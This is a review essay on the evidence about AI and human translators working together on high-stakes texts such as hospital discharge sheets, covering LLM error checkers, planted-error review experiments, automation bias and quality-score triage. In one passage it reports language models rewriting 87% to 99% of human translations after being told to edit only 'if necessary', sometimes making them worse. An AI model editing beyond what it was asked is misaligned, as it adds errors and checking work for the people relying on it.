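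Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators used both CHORUS and an ordinary GPT-5.3 chat window, with different sentences for each tool. With CHORUS they finished 33.8% faster on average (95% confidence interval roughly 23% to 43%) and reported a lower workload. Their translations scored somewhat higher on two automatic measures. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, was 38.0 with CHORUS and 34.9 with the chat window. COMET, a neural model trained on human quality ratings, gave scores of 0.852 and 0.837. About three-quarters of the translators did better with CHORUS on each measure.

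Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to hospitals. The sentences came from literature, news, social media and speech, and the translators worked on them one at a time rather than as whole documents. The chat history was cleared between trials, so the chatbot could not build on earlier edits as CHORUS did. The two conditions also differed in interface and agents, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the system as a whole.

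Most importantly, nobody counted critical errors, which automatic scores can miss. Three experts also rated the translations, but only on whether quality improved during the session. It is therefore unclear whether the translators, who worked a third faster, let through more or fewer wrong numbers.

CHORUS is also not quite an example of human-led work, because in both conditions GPT-5.3 wrote the first draft and the translator revised it. The experiment is better evidence on how to present suggestions than on what happens when a translator writes the text. The design is attractive because a translator who wants help with terminology can get it without reopening the rest of the sentence. The ranking of agents would need care in a high-stakes text, though. If a translator spends a long time polishing style, the accuracy agent may drop down the list when it is most needed. A hospital could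 prevent this by fixing the accuracy agent at the top.

### The model as checker

Human drafts also need checking. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten specialised translators corrected documents that mixed professional human translations with machine output, believing it was all machine output. They edited the human sentences almost as much as the machine's. In at least one language pair, the machine's sentences had slightly fewer omissions or typing errors. The translators may have edited more because they thought they were correcting a machine, but professional translators clearly do leave things out.

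To check a draft, the translator gives the model the source and the translation and asks it to list where their meanings differ. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, tested this on safety-relevant text in operator manuals for farm machinery. The test used 5,332 passages from published translations in 24 languages, each with one planted error. Oksanen tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a very small open model, first without further training and then after training it on correct passages and other planted errors.

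| Planted error | Example | Found before training | Found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | "must not be connected" becomes "may be connected" | 28% | 98% |
| Condition removed | "after cleaning" disappears | 3% | 97% |
| Obligation weakened | "must" becomes "should" | 20% | 96% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 17% | 93% |
| Number changed | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 26% | 85% |
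| Unit changed | millimetres become centimetres | 15% | 62% |

Before training, the model flagged 19% of the planted errors and about the same share of unaltered passages, so its alerts were almost useless. With three worked examples in the prompt, it flagged almost everything. Training raised overall detection to 91% and cut alerts on unaltered passages to about 3%.

The trained checker most often detected errors like the lost "No" from the discharge sheet, but it might miss a wrong dose. When a number had become ten times smaller, it detected the error in only 4% to 55% of cases, depending on the training run, apparently because its training examples had not included that change. It never detected the error when the unit of a tightening torque had changed from newton metres (Nm) to newtons (N).

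Oksanen also wrote a much simpler, rule-based check that extracts the numbers and units from both texts and compares them without a language model. It found every planted number and unit error. It also flagged 38% of harmless changes in notation, such as a different thousands separator, so someone has to adapt the rules to each language. This is probably the first check to run on a discharge sheet, because it needs few resources and wrong doses are the errors hardest to notice in a fluent sentence.

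*Automating translation checks of financial documents using large language models* (Pielka, 2025) supports the same conclusion for German and English financial reports. Small models trained for the task clearly outperformed GPT-4, and a combination of built-in knowledge and machine learning worked best. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the ranking may not hold for current models, but the case for comparing numbers by rule doesn't depend on that ranking.

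Testing a checker on planted errors makes it look better than it will in use. When Oksanen ran the trained checker on 500 unaltered Finnish passages, 19 of its 20 alerts were false. About half of the false alerts came from *tulee*, a normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation, which the checker treated as the weaker "should". Most of the others came from sentences where the Finnish expressed a negative instruction in positive form. The one correct alert was for a missing "whenever possible".

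Nineteen false alerts in 500 passages is a tolerable burden for the translator, who can usually remember why they worded a sentence as they did. A reviewer who did not write the translation has to work that out each time. Passages without an alert pose a more serious risk. Oksanen warns that reviewers may come to trust the checker's "Same meaning" label and skim any passage that has it.

Tests on translators' own mistakes are harder to find. Minder and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment GPT-4o found 185 of 289 terminology errors (64%) in translations by master's students. However, the abstract of the paper on that experiment, *Testing LLMs' Capabilities in Annotating Translations Based on an Error Typology* (Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler, 2025), describes the texts as output from DeepL and ChatGPT. It is therefore unclear how far the figure applies to human drafts. If it does,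 a translator who relied on the model alone would have missed about a third of the terminology errors.

### Why the checker should not rewrite

The best argument against letting the model fix the problems it finds is how heavily models edited in the study by Marmonier and colleagues. The prompt asked for edits only "if necessary", yet the open models rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments, against 52.2% for human editors (elsewhere the paper gives an average of 42.8%). The two Olmo models made the human drafts much worse on an automatic error score, raising the average from 3.02 to more than 5.

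If a model rewrites 87 of a translator's 100 finished sentences, the translator has to compare all 87 with the source again, including many that were already right. A checker that only flags sentences would raise about four alerts at the rate found in Oksanen's Finnish test. The models and texts differ, so this comparison is only rough, but the rewriting model still creates more checking than it saves.

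A bad rewrite does more harm than a false alert because it puts a new error into a sentence that someone had already translated correctly. A false alert takes a minute of the translator's time and leaves the sentence unchanged. Rewriting is riskier still in long texts. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of models revising literary translations, found that the models tend to leave out significant amounts of content when the input is longer than about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words).

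Even people can make a translation less accurate when they rewrite it for style. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) compared two professional translations of the same texts and found that the one heavily edited for fluency conveyed the source less accurately.

A useful alert quotes the words in the source and the translation that seem not to match and names the suspected problem, without suggesting a fix. The translator then decides whether to change anything and writes any changes. *Investigating student engagement with AI-driven feedback in translation revision* (Xu, Su and Liu, 2025) describes a similar division of labour in teaching, in which ChatGPT commented on master's students' translations and the students revised them.

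The translator also needs to check what the model quotes. In Oksanen's test, when the trained checker correctly flagged a unit error, it quoted the right values only 39% to 74% of the time. Models can also misplace an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) dealt with this by searching the text for the words the model had quoted and marking the first match. On a discharge sheet where "5 mg" appears three times, the first match could be the wrong one, so the translator should go back to the English sentence before changing the Spanish.

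The value of flags also depends on who receives them. In *Smarter edits?*, highlighting suspected errors did not make professionals faster or more accurate at post-editing machine drafts. Translators checking their own text may find flags easier to judge because they already know the source well, but the experiment did not test this.

### When suggestions become the draft

Human-led work can gradually become AI-led. A translator begins by accepting the model's suggestions for the ends of sentences. Because the suggestions are mostly good, the translator starts to wait for them, and soon the model is filling in whole sentences that the translator reads and approves. The model is then writing the draft, although the translator still bills and signs for it as a human translation.

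In *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019), three translators could start each sentence from a machine translation, a stored translation or nothing. They chose the machine translation about 80% of the time and then edited it. This may have been sensible, since a good suggestion saves typing. But they differed in which sentences they handled this way, which suggests that their choices depended on habit as well as on the quality of the suggestion.

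A suggestion can also influence the final text even when the translator edits it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to the first value or version a person sees. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited translations with translations written from scratch across five translation directions, reasoning that machine output primes the translator and leaves traces in the final text. The edited versions showed what the paper's subtitle calls "an exacerbated translationese", a stronger form of the simplified, source-like language typical of translations. *A Set of Recommendations* cites further studies in which traces of the machine's wording survived manual editing.

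These studies show that suggestions influence wording, but not that they cause translation errors. A sentence can keep the machine's word order and still give the right dose. None of the studies measured how often a translator who would have written "5 mg" unaided accepts "2 mg" because it was already on the screen, which is the rate that matters for a high-stakes text. CHORUS couldn't measure this either, because all its participants began with a machine draft.

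The slide is easy to detect because the software can log where each sentence came from. Suppose a consent form has 200 sentences and the translator accepted 160 of them whole. Those 160 are post-edited machine translation, and the hospital should have them reviewed as such, regardless of what it calls the job. Per-word pay gives the translator a reason to accept more sentences, since accepting a sentence earns as much as writing one.

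A simple precaution is to set the software to suggest nothing until the translator has typed the first few words. In the warfarin sheet, those words would be "No tome", based on the translator's own reading of the English. For the most dangerous sentences, such as doses and prohibitions, the translator can turn suggestions off and use the model only to check the translation afterwards.

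## How many serious errors reviewers catch

Three numbers determine how many translations still contain a critical error after review. Call the share of drafts with a critical error e. Call the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and fixes, the catch rate, c. Reviewers can also introduce critical errors while editing, for instance by retyping a dose wrongly, so let i be the share of texts in which this happens. The share of finished texts with a critical error, the residual, is then

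residual = e(1 − c) + i.

Suppose a model translates 1,000 patient leaflets and 40 of the drafts contain one critical error each, so that e is 4%. If reviewers fix 30 of the 40 and damage two leaflets that were fine, c is 75%, i is 0.2% and 12 bad leaflets reach patients. (The formula slightly overcounts when a new error lands in a leaflet that still has an old one.)

The same formula describes human-led work. Here e is the share of texts in which the translator makes a critical error, and c is the catch rate of the check that follows, by a model, a second translator or both. Errors that enter when the translator acts on the check's alerts are counted in i. A translator who makes critical errors in 1% of leaflets leaves 10 bad leaflets in 1,000 if nobody checks them, which is fewer than the 12 above. A translator who makes them in 3% needs a check that catches at least 60% to get down to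 12.

### Experiments with planted errors

The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors a draft contained before review. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers fix.

The 2026 experiment in *Smarter edits?*, led from Leiden University, did this with eight experienced freelance translators working from English into Dutch. Each post-edited eight texts of about 200 words, half of them news and half biomedical. A language model had produced the drafts, and the researchers inserted two critical errors into each one, such as a wrong negation, a serious mistranslation or a serious omission. Every translator worked on two texts in each of four conditions:

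- plain post-editing, with no help
- highlights from quality estimation, which is software that marks doubtful words without having a correct translation to compare them with
- highlights on words that a language model changed when asked to correct the draft
- the model-based highlights together with the model's suggested corrections

In plain post-editing, the translators fixed 62.5% of the planted errors. Both kinds of highlight raised this to 90.6%, while highlights with suggestions raised it to 84.4%. The paper attributes the gap between the last two figures to chance, which is reasonable because the difference is two errors.

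The paper's counts don't match its percentages. Eight translators, each with two texts per condition and two planted errors per text, would face 32 planted errors per condition. Fixing 20, 29 and 27 of these gives exactly the published percentages. But the paper's table lists 80, 125 and 121 fixed errors, and its text gives 128 planted errors, which is the total for all four conditions. The percentages are probably right, since they also fit the paper's separate averages for news (79%) and biomedical texts (83%).

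With only 32 errors per condition, all these rates are rough. Even if the 32 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for plain post-editing would run from about 45% to 77%.

For the 1,000 leaflets, with i set to zero, plain review at 62.5% leaves 15 of the 40 critical errors in place. Highlights at 90.6% leave about 4. However, the second figure assumes that the software highlights every critical error. In the experiment, the quality estimation tool found only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and the researchers marked the other five by hand because they wanted to know whether well-placed highlights help. A hospital has nobody to do that. If its tool highlights 11 in every 16 critical errors and reviewers catch the others at the plain rate, the overall catch rate is

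c = (11/16 × 90.6%) + (5/16 × 62.5%) ≈ 82%,

and about 7 bad leaflets remain. If the reviewers read only the highlighted passages, the second term disappears and about 15 remain, the same as with no highlights at all.

Translators without highlights missed four times as many planted errors as those with them, but overall quality scores were almost the same in all four conditions. A hospital that judged highlights by average quality would have concluded that they made no difference.

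### A larger study with lower catch rates

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recruited 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them edited translations, half into Italian and half into Dutch, while the others prepared the highlights or judged the results. The task covered about 6,800 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. An older translation model had translated the texts, and the researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations.

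Six of the 24 worked without highlights. Six saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, which was meant to show the best that highlighting could achieve. Six saw highlights from a quality estimation tool, and six saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty. An appendix gives the catch rate for each group, and the last column below applies these rates to the leaflets.

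| Experiment | Help for the reviewer | Planted errors fixed | Bad leaflets left, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smarter edits?* | None | 62.5% | 15 |
| *Smarter edits?* | Highlights, either kind | 90.6% | 4 |
| *Smarter edits?* | Highlights with suggestions | 84.4% | 6 |
| Sarti and colleagues | None | 44% | 22 |
| Sarti and colleagues | Highlights based on other professionals' edits | 63% | 15 |
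| Sarti and colleagues | Highlights from quality estimation | 60% | 16 |
| Sarti and colleagues | Highlights based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 16 |

Sarti and colleagues summarise the gain as 16–20% more critical errors edited, by which they mean percentage points. Both experiments suggest that highlights help, but the share of serious errors reviewers caught, both with and without highlights, differed between the two.

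The uncertainty-based highlights marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators fixed only 60% of them. Frequent false alarms may be one reason. These highlights covered 16% of the text in Italian and 20% in Dutch, and translators changed a quarter or less of the highlighted text. One participant described highlights as "more of an eye distraction". Translators who check many highlights and find nothing wrong may reasonably stop treating them as warnings. In the Leiden experiment, the researchers labelled the errors they marked by hand as major, which may have made those errors stand out more.

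Highlights did not make the translators faster overall, and their speed depended more on the individual. Of those who had highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, taking up to twice as long, but two-thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stopped to check highlighted medical terms, whereas they could fix problems of style quickly. The extra time spent checking may be worthwhile for a hospital.

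Most translators in the study believed that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Five of the eight translators in *Smarter edits?* also thought that highlights made no difference. The measured catch rates suggest that they were wrong, so an organisation can't learn its catch rate by asking its reviewers. It could instead plant errors in some drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before release. A precise estimate would take time, because 32 planted errors give a margin of about 16 percentage points either way, and narrowing that to five points would take roughly 360.

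### Which errors got through

Sarti and colleagues also list the catch rate for each planted error. Each group had only six translators, so the individual rates are uncertain, but some are directly relevant to the discharge sheet.

One planted error closely resembled the lost "No". The English sentence reported that researchers had found no significant differences, and the altered translation left out the negation. Three of the six translators without highlights restored it. Only seven of the 18 with highlights did, although the error was highlighted for 15 of the 18. Highlights may work poorly for this kind of error because they can only mark words that are present, and the words next to a missing negation are usually correct.

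Four of the six unaided translators corrected a wrong number, as did five of six in each highlighted group. When two numbers had been swapped, only one unaided translator noticed, compared with two to four of six in each highlighted group. Swapped numbers are presumably harder to catch because both appear in the source, so a reviewer who only checks that each number is there will find nothing wrong. On a discharge sheet, such an error could swap a patient's morning and evening doses.

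All the unaided translators missed the same three of the four wrong acronyms. Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so organisations gain less from adding a second reviewer who works the same way. If each reviewer caught 44% of critical errors and their misses were independent, both would miss about 32%, but the figures in the appendix imply that two unaided translators would both have missed about 40%. A different kind of check, such as the rule-based comparison of numbers that Oksanen tested, is more likely to find what the first reviewer overlooked.

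The appendix also offers a small test of the assumption that reviewers catch unmarked errors at their usual rate. The quality estimation tool failed to mark three of the planted errors in either language. Translators who worked with the tool fixed 36% of these, against 39% for translators with no highlights, which is no clear sign that they neglected unmarked text in general. They did better than the unaided translators on two wrong acronyms and worse on the third error, an invented addition. All six unaided translators removed the addition, but only three of the six who had the tool's highlights elsewhere in the text did. Some participants said they disregarded the highlights and checked every sentence because the tool had missed errors, which may explain why translators using the tool did not miss more of the unmarked errors.

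Highlights did not reliably help translators remove major errors in general. Professional annotators examined 148 of the segments before and after editing. Without highlights, the average number of major errors fell from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. The groups with highlights ended with anywhere from 6 to 42 in Italian and from 18 to 32 in Dutch, so some did worse than the translators without them. Each group had only three translators per language, so one careless or careful person could shift the result. The evidence for highlights therefore comes mainly from the planted errors.

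### Errors that reviewers leave and errors they add

Experiments with planted errors measure c but provide little information about i. To measure i, someone has to compare the draft with the edited text and classify every change.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, studied the editing of machine-translated abstracts of scientific papers on language technology. Three neural translation systems, all of an older design than language models, translated the abstracts from English into French. Two groups then edited the drafts. One consisted of 16 researchers in the field, who mostly worked on their own papers. The other consisted of four people from translation and linguistics, who may have been students, teachers or working translators. The detailed comparison covers 24 machine translations that both groups edited.

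| | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors fixed | 255 | 194 |
| Machine errors left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| New errors added | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the final texts | 131 | 190 |

The experts fixed 72% of the machine's errors and the translators fixed 54%. Both groups also introduced errors into text that had been correct. These made up a quarter of the errors in the experts' final versions and 14% of those in the translators'. The experts changed much more of the text, including many passages that were already correct, which gave them more chances to improve it and to damage it.

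The comparison favours the experts because, as authors, they know what their abstracts are supposed to say. A physician reviewing a translation of her own discharge sheet would have a similar advantage if she reads the target language. The experts' versions had better terminology and fewer language errors, but the translators' versions were more faithful to the meaning of the source, which matters most in high-stakes texts. Omissions were among the five most frequent errors for the experts but not for the translators.

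These counts include all errors, most of which were not critical. The few critical errors all came from one text edited by one translator, so the study can't show which group is safer in that respect. It does show that i is not zero for errors in general, and that reviewers who edit freely may add a substantial share of the errors that remain.

None of these studies measured i for critical errors, but even a small value would change the leaflet example. If reviewers introduced a critical error into five of every 1,000 leaflets, plain review would leave 20 bad leaflets instead of 15, and perfect highlights would leave about 9 instead of 4. As the catch rate rises, reviewers' own mistakes account for a larger share of the bad leaflets that remain.

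Review reduces the number of bad texts only if e × c is greater than i. With 40 bad drafts in 1,000, plain review easily meets this condition, removing 25 errors and adding five. If a better model produced only 4 bad drafts, the same reviewers would remove two or three errors and still add five, leaving patients worse off than with no review. The figure of five is hypothetical, and reviewers with less to correct would probably make fewer changes and so introduce fewer errors. Still, as models improve, it becomes more important to keep reviewers from making unnecessary changes and to recheck every sentence they change.

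Current evidence suggests that professional post-editing does far more good than harm. In *Smarter edits?*, an experienced translator judged the drafts and the edited texts. Across all conditions, major errors fell from 0.39 to 0.12 per sentence in the biomedical texts and from 0.62 to 0.10 in the news. The figures for the edited texts include any errors the translators introduced. The edited biomedical texts still had nearly a third as many major errors as the drafts, although the translators had no time limit and were told to take breaks.

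### Fluent wording

The most obvious explanation for missed errors is that the text reads smoothly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises research outside translation in which users mistook the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers for a sign of accuracy. It also describes programmers who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, tested the idea in translation. They had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation, while the other also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French sentence structures, and produced a more idiomatic draft. Twelve master's students, randomly divided into two groups of six, then post-edited one draft or the other in a class of just under two hours.

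| | Plainer draft | More idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Share left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Share fully corrected | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The remaining errors are those students tried to correct but did not fully fix. The idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors than the plainer one, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared in review. On average, about 21.5 of the original errors remained at least partly uncorrected in the plainer draft and 20.4 in the idiomatic one. A hospital that switched to a model with smoother output could see a similar effect, with fewer errors in the draft (lower e) but a smaller share of them caught by reviewers (lower c).

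For example, the editorial said that a war had horrified "European populations". The plainer draft translated this literally, while the idiomatic one used *les opinions publiques*, a natural French phrase for public opinion, and left out "European". Three of the six students did not restore the missing word.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of fluency. The two drafts contained different errors, and the annotators considered some of those in the idiomatic draft more serious. The idiomatic draft also departed further from the structure of the English, so students may have found it harder to match the two texts phrase by phrase. Scourneau and De Faria Pires also suggest that the students with the better draft may have become less vigilant because they had less to do, and they can't rule out that one group was more attentive. The students had little training in post-editing, so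 professionals might do better on both drafts.

Reviewers may miss errors partly because of how they read. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a study by Volkart and colleagues in which students left about half of the machine's errors uncorrected. The students worked almost entirely from the translation unless they had to look at the source first.

### Anchoring

A reviewer who does check the source may still miss an error because the translation has shaped what they expect to read, which would be a form of anchoring. For example, a reviewer who has just read in the Spanish translation that the patient should take ibuprofen expects the same instruction in the English source and may overlook the words "Do not".

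Researchers have shown that anchoring affects translators' wording, as in Toral's work on post-edited texts, but not that it affects which errors reviewers miss. Litwin (2025), in *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, examined 94 student translations of a sentence from a tourist website that awkwardly said one can "determine" some ruins. About 70% of the students kept the sentence's original order, and about 70% kept the ruins as something a visitor sees rather than making them the subject. The study is weak evidence about reviewers of machine drafts because the anchor was the English source, which translators are supposed to follow to some extent, and Litwin did not count missed errors.

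If anchoring does cause reviewers to miss errors, reading each source sentence before its translation should help. This is a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments tested it against reading the translation first.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, and miss its errors, because a machine produced it. It is easily confused with the effect of fluency, since a reviewer might overlook an error in a smooth sentence whoever wrote it. To separate the two, an experiment has to keep the text the same and change only what the reviewer believes about who or what produced it.

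In a 2020 study by Daems and Macken, some professional translators revised machine output that they believed was a human translation, and others revised a human translation that they believed was machine output. According to Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, the translators made the most changes, and improved the text most, when they mistook machine output for a human translation. Automation bias would predict this result, since the translators corrected the machine's errors more when they didn't know a machine had made them.

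Professional habit may also explain the result. Post-editors learn to make only necessary changes, and the translators in the Leiden experiment were told to do the same. They may therefore edit less when they believe a text is machine output, even if they don't trust the machine more. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, but the remedies differ. Reviewers who trust the machine too much need training in how models fail, while those who edit lightly out of habit need clearer instructions about what they must check.

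Li and Daems ran a similar experiment with 16 Chinese master's students, who revised short translations into English without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The human and machine versions had the same number and severity of errors. Like the residual formula, the score for revision quality subtracted the errors a student introduced from those the student corrected. Critical errors counted double. Revision quality depended on the type of text and on whether the students thought a person or a machine had translated it.

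A reviewer's general opinion of machine translation may also affect how many serious errors they catch. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, asked 11 professional legal translators whether they saw machine translation as an aid or a threat, then compared their answers with the quality and speed of their post-editing. With so few participants, the study can suggest that attitudes matter but not establish how much.

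Research on automation in other fields is much older. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises some of it, beginning with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skills they need to do it. A translator who only post-edits may face the same problem, since spotting a subtle mistranslation draws on experience of translating many such sentences unaided. Later research found that people pay less attention to tasks a machine is handling, and a 2012 review covered automation bias in medicine.

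People sometimes check less for reasons other than trust in the machine. In interviews with users of AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. They said they accepted output more readily when it was unimportant. This is mildly reassuring for medical and legal translation, where reviewers know that errors matter. But under time pressure, participants put finishing the task first, and one admitted that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A hospital can't rely on such a reviewer to report superficial checks.

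### Fatigue and the rarity of errors

People watching for a rare signal miss a larger share of its occurrences as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this as a well-documented result of human factors research. Reviewing translations seems similar, especially when a good model gets many sentences in a row right, but the experiments described here did not directly test the effect of error rarity or review length.

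The experiments mostly did not test the effects of fatigue. The Leiden translators worked through about 1,600 words with breaks between texts, probably less than many post-editors handle in a working day. Speed is a separate issue, and Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality. This is evidence against the idea that fast reviewers are careless, but it doesn't show what happens when a deadline forces a slow reviewer to work fast.

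In the two experiments with planted errors, translators caught a smaller share where the errors were rarer. *Smarter edits?* had one planted error in every 100 words and an unaided catch rate of 62.5%, while Sarti and colleagues had about one in every 520 words and a rate of 44%. Research on rare signals would predict a lower rate for rarer errors, but this comparison doesn't test that, because the experiments also used different texts, languages, translation models and planted errors, and both sets of drafts contained other mistakes that took up the translators' attention. In the leaflet example, a reviewer would meet a critical error in only one leaflet out of 25. If rarity does lower the catch rate, reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors in such work than in either experiment.

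A better model can reduce the number of bad leaflets even if its reviewers become less attentive. With 40 bad drafts in 1,000, plain review left 15 bad leaflets. A model that produced fewer than 15 bad drafts per 1,000 would improve on that even if reviewers caught none of them, as long as they added no errors of their own. A smaller improvement may not be enough. If the number of bad drafts fell from 40 to 30 but the catch rate fell from 62.5% to 44%, about 17 bad leaflets would reach patients, two more than before.

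## Quality scores and back-translation as aids to review

If reviewers lose attention when serious errors are rare, a hospital could have quality estimation software score every sentence and ask reviewers to read only the riskiest ones. But a bad translation that gets a good score would then reach the patient without a reviewer having read it.

### Three sources of a score

One kind of scorer is a model trained to reproduce human judgements, using thousands of translations that annotators have graded or marked for errors. Given a new English sentence and its Spanish translation, the model returns a quality score. Some scorers, such as xCOMET, also mark suspect words as minor, major or critical errors. Both highlighting experiments with professional translators used xCOMET.

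Such a scorer may fail on texts unlike those it was trained on. Metzger (2026) tested a slimmed-down public scorer on translations from Pali in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, and it ranked them hardly better than chance. This is a concern for languages such as Somali. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) argues that automatic metrics are particularly valuable for languages with few expert evaluators. But where experts are scarce, a hospital also has little way to check whether the scores are right.

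A general language model can also act as judge. The user gives it the source and the translation and asks for a score from 0 to 100, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the translation contains a serious error. The judge needs no special training and can be a stronger model than the one that translated.

The third source is the translation model's uncertainty. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software can mark the words in the translation that had a low probability. In a sentence about discharge from a wound, for example, *secreción* might have a probability of 50% and *alta* (release from hospital) 45%, which would be a useful warning. However, a model can give a high probability to a wrong word. It can also give a low probability to a correct word because several synonyms would do equally well, which may help to explain why the uncertainty highlights that Sarti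 and colleagues tested marked so much text that translators left unchanged.

### From a score to a decision

To use quality scores to decide which translations need review, someone sets a threshold, and the software publishes translations that score above it and sends those below it to a person. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) translated 28 sentences from English emergency discharge instructions into Chinese with Google Translate and scored the results with COMET-QE, a trained scorer. To choose thresholds, they had a bilingual physician judge 125 sentences from simulated consultations and looked for the scores that best separated good translations from bad ones.

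On a scale from −1 to 1, a translation that scored 0.101 or more was labeled "consistent" with the source. Scores from 0.072 to 0.101 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning, and lower scores meant that it kept only some. The middle band is so narrow that a small change in score could change a sentence's label.

Three bilingual physicians rated the 28 translations separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed that nine could cause moderate to life-threatening harm. If a hospital had published every "consistent" translation and sent the rest to a reviewer, the reviewer would have read 14 sentences, including seven of the nine harmful ones, and the other two would have been published. With the lower threshold of 0.072, the reviewer would have read only four sentences, but seven harmful translations would have been published.

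These sentences were unusually difficult because Mehandru and colleagues chose many that were prone to errors. In ordinary work, false alarms would make up a larger share of what the reviewer reads. At the higher threshold, the scorer flagged seven of the nine harmful translations and seven of the other 19. If the same rates applied to 1,000 translated leaflets, 40 of them harmful, the reviewer would receive about 385 leaflets, of which only about 31 would be harmful.

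### What selective review costs

If people read only what the software flags, the catch rate is

catch rate = share of critical errors flagged × share of flagged errors then fixed.

With the figures from *Smarter edits?* (11 of 16 errors flagged, 90.6% of highlighted errors fixed), the catch rate is about 62%, no better than unaided review of the whole text. The other tool in the experiment, which marked the words that a language model changed, flagged only 10 of the 16 errors, which gives a catch rate of about 57%. These figures come from a small sample and are only an illustration, but they suggest that the software has to flag roughly 69% of critical errors before selective review matches unaided review of the whole text.

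Matching it would still be useful, because the reviewer reads far less. The hospital could use the saved time for a second reader or for texts that nobody translates now. But if the software tends to miss a certain kind of error, such as an omitted word, even a good reviewer won't protect the patients whose sheets contain it.

### Language models as detectors of critical errors

Researchers need translations with known errors to measure how many a detector flags, and the results depend heavily on where those errors came from. Chopra and colleagues tested detectors on three collections of English–German translations. SynCED-EnDe contains mostly errors its makers created on purpose. WMT-22 is large, and about one in 18 of its translations is bad. WMT-21 has subtler shifts of meaning.

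The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for detection no better than chance. Unlike simple accuracy, it doesn't give a high score to a detector that calls every translation good when most of them are.

| Detector | SynCED-EnDe | WMT-22 | WMT-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted without examples | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
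| XLM-R-large, an older type of model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after further training | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The prompted language models were nearly perfect on the artificial errors, but they did worse than the much smaller XLM-R on the other two collections. The paper's conclusion that language models outperform older ones therefore holds mainly after further training. That training used about 170,000 labelled translations from the same three collections, and a hospital is unlikely to have comparable data for its own documents.

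Asking the same model several times helped little. On WMT-21, GPT-4o scored 0.41 with a carefully tuned prompt and 0.42 by majority vote over three answers. Presumably a model that misses an error once will often miss it again.

GPT-4o is several generations old, and current models would probably do better on all three collections. But a vendor's figures from artificial errors may still be a poor guide to performance on the errors that a translation model makes on its own, so a buyer should ask for results on real errors.

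### Review under a fixed budget

A hospital with one part-time reviewer has to decide which texts that person should read in the hours available, so it can't choose a threshold freely. Metzger studied this problem with ancient Buddhist texts, for which qualified readers are scarce. Three models translated 15,493 Pali passages into English. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each scored the same sample of 3,000 translations from 0 to 100 without seeing a human translation. Metzger averaged the scores and ranked the sample from most to least suspect.

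The sample contained 207 major errors. Metzger then repeated the ranking with weaker judges from the same class as the translating models, and no judge scored its own translations.

| Share of the sample a person reads | Translations read | Major errors among them, stronger judges | Major errors among them, weaker judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 123 (59%) | 90 (43%) |
| 10% | 300 | 169 (82%) | 127 (61%) |
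| 20% | 600 | 196 (95%) | 164 (79%) |

When the stronger judges ranked the translations, the first 150 contained 123 major errors and the last 300 contained 27. A reviewer working down the list would find an error in most texts at first and in about one in 11 by the end. Whether to keep reviewing depends on how much harm a missed error could do.

At a budget of 10%, the stronger judges exceeded the rough break-even point of 69%, and the weaker ones did not. If reviewers fixed 90.6% of what they were shown, selective review would leave about 10 of the 40 bad leaflets uncorrected with the stronger judges and 18 with the weaker ones. Unaided review of every leaflet would leave 15. These estimates combine rates from very different texts, so they don't predict what would happen in a hospital, but they show how much the outcome depends on the judge. A hospital that already translates with the best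 available model may have no stronger model to judge the translations.

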